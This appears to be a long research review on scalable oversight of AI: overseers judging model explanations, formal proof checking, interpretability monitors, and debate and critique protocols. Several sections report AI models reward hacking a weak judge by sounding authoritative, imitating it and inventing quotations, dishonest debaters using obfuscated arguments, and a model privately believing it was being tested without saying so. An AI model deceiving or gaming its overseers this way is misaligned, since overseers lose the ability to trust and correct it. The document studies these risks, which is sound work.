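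The tutor lost little of its own problem-solving ability when it was trained to teach. In one version with a strict penalty, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 86.1% on grade-school problems and from 75.4% to 73.6% on harder competition problems. When the tutor could plan its replies privately, it did slightly better on the harder problems than before training. The losses were somewhat larger on a separate tutoring benchmark, where one trained version solved 79% of problems, compared with 87% before training. That drop is still much smaller than the 20 points that Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost.

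Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the tutor with only one simulated student and did not test it on real students. Adak and colleagues warn that a tutor trained this way may learn shortcuts that work only on the simulator. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) argues that nobody can tell whether such a tutor is reliable without first checking the simulated students. If the simulated student is too capable, training will give the tutor the curse of knowledge, because the tutor will learn to skip steps that a person needs.

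In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated students on records of real people to make them more realistic. Their chess simulators predicted a particular player's next move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating that player. They also found the best move after a tutor's hint 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The researchers count this higher rate as a strength, but it may not be realistic. Few people would find the best move nine times out of ten, and because a language model wrote the hints, there is no record of how the real players respond to them.

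They then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a position and a player's bad move, then wrote guidance for the player. Its reward depended on how much better the simulated player's next attempt was. In a blind test, eight competitive chess players compared its guidance with that of two other tutors, one that had received no reinforcement learning and one that had trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player.

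| Tutor | Guidance free of misleading errors | Teaching quality (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with the new simulator | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues credit the better simulator, but the winning tutor's reward also included a penalty for guidance that misdescribed the board and a term favoring the intended teaching style. The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 had neither, and the two largest gains were in the columns that match them. The remaining column, teaching quality, improved by about a quarter of a point over that tutor, in a study with only 74 sets of ratings. The raters were strong players judging whether guidance would help someone else, so the study did not measure whether weaker players learned from it.

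## When an overseer relies on one model's explanation

Premise 4 is that oversight fails when explanations leave out what a weaker reader needs. An overseer with only one explanation can reject correct work because she can't follow it, or accept wrong work because the explanation convinces her. The curse of knowledge most directly predicts the first mistake, because an explainer who overestimates what the reader knows leaves gaps in good arguments. Most of the recent evidence from human studies concerns the second mistake.

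### What each error costs

Suppose a model gives and explains 100 answers, 90 of them correct. If the explanations are clear, the overseer accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If they are unclear, she still accepts 20% of the wrong answers but only 60% of the correct ones. If they are persuasive whether or not the answer is right, she accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

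| Explanations | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | 9 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Unclear | 54 | 36 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Persuasive | 81 | 9 | 6 | 6.9% |

Unclear explanations lead the overseer to reject many correct answers, but the answers she accepts are almost as reliable as before. She also knows that something is wrong, because she is rejecting nearly half of what the model gives her. Persuasive explanations triple the number of wrong answers she accepts, and she has no way of noticing.

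The example assumes that an overseer who can't follow an explanation doesn't just trust the model. Suppose instead that she can follow only 60% of the explanations, judges those as well as she judges clear ones, and accepts the rest. She then accepts 94% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones, so 5.8% of the answers she accepts are wrong. If she rejects everything she can't follow, that share stays at 2.4%, but she rejects 41 correct answers. The curse of knowledge can therefore lead overseers to accept wrong answers or to reject correct ones, depending on what they do when they can't follow an explanation.

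### Do explanations improve judgment or only trust?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both errors. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew the basics of these subjects, but most could not solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. The researchers split participants into five groups of 25 and varied what each group saw with the answers.

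| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this. With the trace, participants accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones, which is what a useful explanation should achieve. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the increase could easily be due to chance. A more troubling result is that participants who read a full trace still accepted more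 than half of the wrong answers.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw only a model's prediction answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, and those who also saw its explanation answered 72.5%. The model alone scored 60%, so people with its explanations outperformed it. They were also better at finding the right answer when the model was wrong. Expert explanations raised accuracy to only 55.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models are unusually bad explainers.

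An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check an explanation against the text. A reader who has forgotten her chemistry can't check a claim about a reaction this way. Phi-3-Mini had a similar problem with the science traces in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment.

If this is the reason, an explanation should help more when it points to outside evidence. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing a model's claims to research papers, reports that explanations in that study made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could verify reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

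### Confirmation bias and simple deference

The overseer in the invented example would judge 90 of the 100 answers correctly if she accepted them all. With clear explanations, she judges 89 correctly, accepting 81 correct answers and rejecting eight wrong ones. When a model is usually right, an oversight method therefore has to do better than accepting every answer, which requires no understanding.

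Recchia, Mangat and colleagues made this comparison in *Confirmation Bias*, a 2026 paper from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read a long answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time," and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI, they gave a final probability.

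Half of the participants also received six suggestions, written by the same model, on what to investigate to check its answer. Recchia and colleagues had expected this guidance to help, but participants who received it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted its answer every time would have done at least as well as the average participant, without doing any research.

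Participants judged answers better after reading the model's answers and doing research than they did unaided. Their odds on the right answer roughly tripled between the first estimate and the last, enough to move someone from 50% to about 76%. But participants also became more confident in the model's wrong answers after reading them, and the research meant to expose those mistakes raised their confidence further on average. The increase was smaller than for correct answers, so the research was still of some use.

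Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Having heard that the model was usually right, participants seem to have counted any fact that agreed with part of its answer as support for the whole. Some said they had deferred to the model. One wrote that their research on a legal question had not brought them close to the answer, so they had no choice but to lean toward the AI's. Under these conditions, people who were lost did not reject the model's work, although the curse of knowledge alone would suggest that they would.

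The guidance was also mediocre. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions the model had got wrong and thought that only 39% would probably help a nonexpert find the right answer, or 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. A current model might do much better. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple procedures they tested.

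In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people talked freely with a model about similar questions. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who had not read the arguments answered 69% of the questions correctly, significantly fewer than the 75% the model got right alone. Those who had read them scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting the model's first answer, even though asking questions should help an overseer recover steps the model skipped.

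This seems to contradict the study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its transcripts. On the exam questions, participants whose final answer was right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those whose answer was wrong, and people who sent no messages did best. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

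That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Suppose an overseer is sure of her answers to 30 out of 100 questions, and all 30 are right. The model gets 75 right, including 20 of her 30, so she can correct ten of its mistakes and together they get 85. If a later model gets 95 right, including all 30 of hers, she contributes nothing. In neither case does she have to judge an explanation. The reanalysis found no such pattern for the questions about long stories, which participants could not have answered from memory.

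Other research is consistent with this. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that when the AI was better than the people, the two working together usually did worse than the AI alone. When the people were better, the combination usually outperformed either alone.

### Consultants who argue for the wrong answer

Deference stops paying off if the model argues for the wrong answer half the time, as it does in the harsher form of consultancy. The judge's accuracy is then

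½ × (share of right answers accepted) + ½ × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and a judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is 70%. If a more persuasive consultant, also right half the time, gets her to accept 95% of right answers but reject only 15% of wrong ones, her accuracy falls to 55%. If both consultants were right 90% of the time, the same change would raise her accuracy from 78% to 87%, even though she would be much worse at catching errors.

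Results from consultancy fit this pattern. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from a consultant. Their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, and they tended to become more confident whether or not they were right. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained consultants to argue better, judges averaged 68% accuracy with a single consultant and were no more accurate with the most skilled consultants than with less skilled ones.

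A more skilled explainer can also make oversight worse. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The decline looks like what the pessimistic prediction describes, but it happened because the consultants persuaded the judges, while the curse of knowledge predicts that readers will struggle to follow stronger models.

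AI judges may be no better protected. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, showed a pattern consistent with deferring to the single advocate, whatever the judge had believed beforehand.

Consultancy exaggerates how often an overseer would meet a model arguing for something false. It is still useful because it tests whether she can tell when the model is wrong. An overseer who agrees with a model that is right 99% of the time will rarely go wrong, but she may be as helpless as these judges when the model is wrong. A model that is trying to mislead her can also choose which cases to get wrong.

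### Feeling that one has understood

An overseer may feel she has understood an explanation when she has not. After participants judged each answer, Palod and colleagues asked them whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached that answer. The published percentages imply that, among people who read full traces, those who said the trace had helped accepted about 89% of correct answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Those who said it had not helped accepted about 53% of correct answers and 22% of wrong ones.

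The direction of causation is unclear. Participants answered the question after giving their verdict, so those who had already decided that an answer was right may have been more inclined to call the trace helpful. The traces for wrong answers may also have been more confusing, and if so, the confusion was a useful warning. Rewriting an explanation to read smoothly would remove that warning without correcting the answer.

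Participants also called 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. But the arguments could not have shown them this, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written them afterward from only the problem and the answer. It was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

One participant in the confirmation bias study learned a great deal about a medical condition and still missed the AI's error. They followed all of the suggested lines of research and felt that they had learned what the condition was and how serious it could be. Because they found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI," they wrongly concluded that it must be right. They had not learned what would distinguish the two possible answers.

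People's impressions of an explanation are sometimes accurate. In the LSAT study, participants rated the model's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, and those explanations also led to the highest accuracy. Perhaps people can tell that they have understood an argument when all of its parts are in front of them. But an overseer working outside her field may not know which parts to look for.

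### Formal checking

An overseer can avoid both errors by relying less on the explanation. In mathematics, she can ask for a proof that the Lean software can check. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and holds, roughly, that waves can become extremely concentrated only briefly. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. It published both on October 26.

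Another OpenAI proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down, and Scientific American writes that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness." A model with a severe curse of knowledge could leave out every lemma a human reader needs, but Lean would still reject a formal proof with a gap. Confident phrasing that might persuade a human reader also has no effect on a proof-checker.

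The overseer still has to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem she cares about. Suppose someone translates a conjecture into Lean and accidentally includes two assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the statement in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof. When Leech and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's earlier release of 372 results on October 10, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement is much less work than reading a proof, because the statement and its definitions may fit on a page. But it requires expertise that a weaker overseer may lack, and she might have to ask a model to explain the definitions.

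As with the Riemann proof, people still have to work to understand a proof after it has been certified. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data," and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them. OpenAI had promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the earlier release, to improve the exposition in future papers. In a Quanta Magazine article about one of Alpöge's proofs, the mathematician Abouzaid said that a formalization was making the community confident in the statement, but that the effort to digest the proof had only just begun.

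OpenAI's October 26 announcement also shows the limits of formal checking. Of its three results, the two in mathematics and computer science came with Lean proofs. The third, on the mathematical existence of the theory that describes the force inside atomic nuclei, did not, and physicists had to begin reviewing it themselves. Outside mathematics, engineers can prove that a program meets a specification, but someone has to write the specification first.

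### Reading a model's internal activity

When no certificate is available, researchers can look inside the model for signs that its explanation is misleading. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says this has become more urgent at Anthropic because, as models improve, more of their thinking may not appear in the text they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some of the strongest current evidence for premise 3, at least for overseers who rely on reasoning traces.

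A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate them into English. The method uses two copies of the model being studied. The first turns a list of numbers into a short text, and the second receives only this text and reconstructs the list from it. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. If the second copy can recover the numbers from the text alone, the text must contain much of their information.

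Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped Anthropic find cases in which the model believed that researchers were testing it but didn't say so. The researchers also gave the translations to AI agents whose task was to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they did better than agents using other methods.

However, the translation is also an explanation and shares some of the weaknesses of other explanations. The training doesn't directly reward the text for being true or easy for people to read. The text has to work for a reader that began as a copy of the model, similar to the equal-sized verifier in prover-verifier training, so it could in principle leave out what a person would need. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts nevertheless became more informative over training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method,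 notes that translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network researchers examine. It recommends confirming recurring themes by other means before treating them as findings.

Lindsey says Anthropic has also shifted from trying to fully explain how models work toward research that could improve safety within six to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already uses monitors based on models' internal activity, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

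Even a perfect translation of a model's internal activity would help with only some of an overseer's problems. If the model leaves out a lemma that it represents internally as false, the translation might expose the deception. If it represents a false lemma as true, its internal activity will look the same as if the lemma were true, so the overseer still has to check the mathematics. She could also misread an accurate translation of reasoning she can't follow. Developers would make matters worse if they rewarded models for internal activity that looks harmless when translated, because the models could learn to tailor that activity to the overseer, as well as their explanations.

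## When a second model argues or criticises: debate and critique

An overseer who can't follow one model's explanation could ask a second model to argue against it. In experiments, this has helped people and some AI judges, mainly by giving them a specific objection to check. It has helped much less when the judge couldn't check the objection or didn't try. A weak enough judge may also believe an objection the critic made up.

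### A debate with a missing step

Suppose a model recommends halving a man's dose of a drug because his kidney tests have worsened. It doesn't mention that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, so a judge without medical training can't see why the tests matter. A second model argues for keeping the dose the same.

The opponent might object that nobody has explained what the kidneys have to do with the dose. The first model can then explain, and the judge gets the missing step without having to notice the gap herself. The opponent might also supply the step while attacking it, for example by arguing that only a little of the drug leaves through the kidneys. Or it might exploit the judge's confusion by telling her that kidney tests are irrelevant to this drug, which may sound reasonable because she has never seen the connection. Whether she recovers depends on whether the first model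 gets another turn and identifies what she has missed.

Two equally capable debaters may both think the connection is too obvious to mention. They would then argue about what seems disputable to them, such as whether the latest test was reliable, and the judge would follow neither side. Competition doesn't automatically correct this, because an opponent has a reason to attack a gap only if it expects the judge to see one.

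Researchers often use the same model on both sides of a debate, and two copies of a model will presumably misjudge a reader in the same way. Using different models may not help much. In Li and colleagues' study of exam questions, the models' difficulty ratings resembled one another more than they resembled students' results. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a correlation between judges' errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels of identical Qwen3 models on one test, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. Panels that mixed model families still did worse than independent judges would have. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that AI judges share training data and methods. Debaters also share these, but neither paper measured how debaters misjudge their audience.

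### The original argument for debate

Irving and colleagues argue that a judge can decide a debate without following the whole explanation. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims that together imply it. The opponent picks one it thinks is false, the first debater splits that one, and they continue until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check. If an argument has a million steps and each round halves the disputed part, 20 rounds are enough to reach a single step.

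*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the second objects to the step where the code calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

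Irving and colleagues proved that, with two perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can correctly judge any problem in PSPACE. A polynomial amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists think that the judge could not solve many of these alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, in theory, she has to inspect only a small part of the debate.

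If debate worked this way in practice, premise 4 would be much weaker. A skipped step would matter only if the debaters disagreed about it, and then they would have to spell it out. But the proof assumes the judge answers the last small question correctly. If both debaters wrongly believe she can answer a question, they will stop too early, so the curse of knowledge could still lead to the wrong outcome.

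The informal argument that lying is harder than refuting a lie also has a gap, because a debater that sincerely believes a false claim isn't lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) notes that such a debater might argue as effectively as an honest opponent who is right.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The original proof also assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct what researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which a fatal error was very hard to locate even when both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong.

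A simple example uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which, because that ability would let it factor the number. It can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long proof that is correct.

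Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why factoring is so hard. In their physics examples, the honest and dishonest arguments were much harder to tell apart. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the error. The other 98% of the time, she sees only correct steps, as she would in a correct argument.

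The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. It picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim by choosing another in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either reached a true claim or got the judge to assume so many false ones that it can easily defend another.

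A debater that understood the judge perfectly would still be unable to find the flaw, so the curse of knowledge does not cause this problem. Barnes and Christiano trace it to the difference between an expert's reasons and an argument that a layperson can check. An expert can be justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Her confidence may depend on concepts the layperson lacks, or on having seen many similar cases. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that an argument may be short in a form an AI can judge but impossibly long in a form a person can judge.

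### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover gets a larger reward for finding larger errors in the estimates, provided it correctly says whether they are too high or too low.

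Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, and one is false but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still give the conclusion a 0% chance. To get a large reward, the prover would have to pick the false claim, for which 90% is far too high. It will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten points too low. The prover therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

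Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only under two assumptions. The prover must know the correct answer to every smaller claim in its argument, and the argument must be stable, so that slight doubts about the smaller claims cannot add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, stability requires that

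probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the debate is about whether most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, which gives a ρ of 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. But a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. With a 1% chance of error in each step, the proof could be certain to fail, because the errors might be spread so that exactly one step is always wrong.

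The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than long chains of deduction, in which one false lemma invalidates the argument. It rejects a correct argument if an honest prover can't find a stable way to present it. The reward that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover also shrinks as 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate that splits claims d times, so with a ρ of 4 and three splits, it is 1/256. The bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra claim that the estimator has to consider at once. Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.

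Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) tried to train language models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the result is weak evidence about how well capable models would play.

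### Gaps in information and gaps in ability

Early experiments mostly studied information gaps by giving debaters a story that the judge could not read. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in this setting. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges, and that judges did better when the researchers had optimized the debaters to be persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reached a similar conclusion by training debaters against copies of themselves. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method for which judges became significantly more accurate as the models became more skilled. These results count against premise 3 for this type of task, because the same judge did better with stronger explainers.

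However, debaters can close an information gap by quoting the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too. They suggest that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her verify an answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested judges that had the same information as the debaters but were weaker models. Debate did not consistently beat letting these judges answer alone.

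*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debate across an ability gap, with people as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments in three turns each of at most 100 words. People without expertise chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

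The 16-point rise probably exaggerates the benefit. The group started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely confused everyone would also have raised its accuracy toward 50%. The final figure of 57.6% comes from only about 90 people, too few to distinguish it reliably from chance. Two more groups also read debates and gave new answers before discussing them. The published percentages imply that accuracy across all three groups, more than 300 people in total, rose from about 48% to 59%, which is better evidence of a real but smaller benefit.

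Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, and none of the three small open-weight judges improved. This fits the prediction that oversight fails when the gap between debaters and judge is wide, though small models may struggle with any long transcript, however well the debaters explain themselves.

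In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how the gap in ability between overseer and overseen affects oversight. They treated oversight as a game and used Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. A model's skill at each game rises with its general ability, except at the bottom, where it is too weak to play, and at the top, where more ability no longer helps. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if each trusted model checked a stronger one, which became the next trusted model.

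With a gap of 400 points in general ability, overseers succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. This supports the prediction that oversight gets worse as the gap widens, but not necessarily the pessimistic argument's explanation, since a stronger model might win either because its explanations are hard to follow or because it lies more skillfully.

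People's verdicts also depend partly on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tactics shifted human judges toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the models change their answers. They used 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Weak AI judges answered 19.6% of the questions correctly on their own. After a standard debate they answered 49.2% correctly, about what they would have got by picking one of the two models' answers at random. The judges scored 57.0% when they read two separate explanations, and 62.1% when the models worked together to resolve their disagreement.

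The judges contributed little to that last result. When the models agreed on an answer, the judge accepted it at least 99% of the time. Always trusting the more accurate model of each pair would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues' method therefore gets around poor explanations by barely relying on the overseer's understanding. That is safe only if the models are honest and don't make the same mistake.

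### Pointing out one error

A critique should be easier to follow than a full explanation. If a solution has ten steps, and a reader has an independent 80% chance of following each, she has only about an 11% chance of following the whole solution. If a critic points to one bad step, she needs to follow only that step.

Elasky and colleagues tested this with programming problems and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, the same model acting as a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge saw only the proposer's defense. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

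| Debaters and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
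| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

When debate helped, almost all the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions, because the critic gave them something specific to test, such as an input that would make the program fail. A judge can try that input without understanding how the program works.

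In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. The judges also checked less once they had a critique, and tended to summarize it. A short critique therefore doesn't help a reader who accepts it without checking.

Debate helped on the logic puzzles, where the gaps in problem-solving ability were widest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a wide gap is enough to make oversight fail. But there were only five pairings, and the judges for the logic puzzles were among the most capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

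Critics may also improve along with the models they criticize. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but the models were also better critics. They also cite evidence that AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, both with and without a critic. They used a weaker Gemini model as the judge, with no access to the right answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval by taking shortcuts, sounding authoritative and inserting comments that imitated the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer.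 A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%.

The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and these objections convinced the judge. So a second model can expose the kind of gap that the curse of knowledge would produce. Here, though, the solver had probably learned to skip steps because the judge accepted solutions without them, regardless of what the solver believed the judge knew.

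The critic also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the judge is weak and the critic has learned to exploit it.

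Another of their experiments separated finding errors from explaining them. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or its feedback too noisy, but the same pattern might appear if the critic was wrong about what the judge could follow.

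Without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error. A short critique can also show that a step is missing without showing that the answer is wrong, so a judge who has to rule on the answer may still need to work it out herself.

### Judges who ask questions or show what they understood

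A judge who could ask about the kidneys would not have to wait for the opponent to raise the subject. Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions and decide when to end the debate. They thought this helped explain why their experiment succeeded where earlier ones had failed, but their debates were also longer and their judges could not read the story, so the effect of the questions is unclear. Elasky and colleagues tested questions separately, in a preliminary experiment with an AI judge, and found no significant effect, which they say agrees with Khan and colleagues' results. Questions may do little because the judge first has to notice that she is confused, and the Chinese listeners who overestimated their understanding often failed to notice.

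Barnes and Christiano let the opponent question a debater through a procedure they call cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about later attacks on the argument, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids them. Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, and it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It could reveal a step the debater skipped, but only if the opponent thinks to ask about it.

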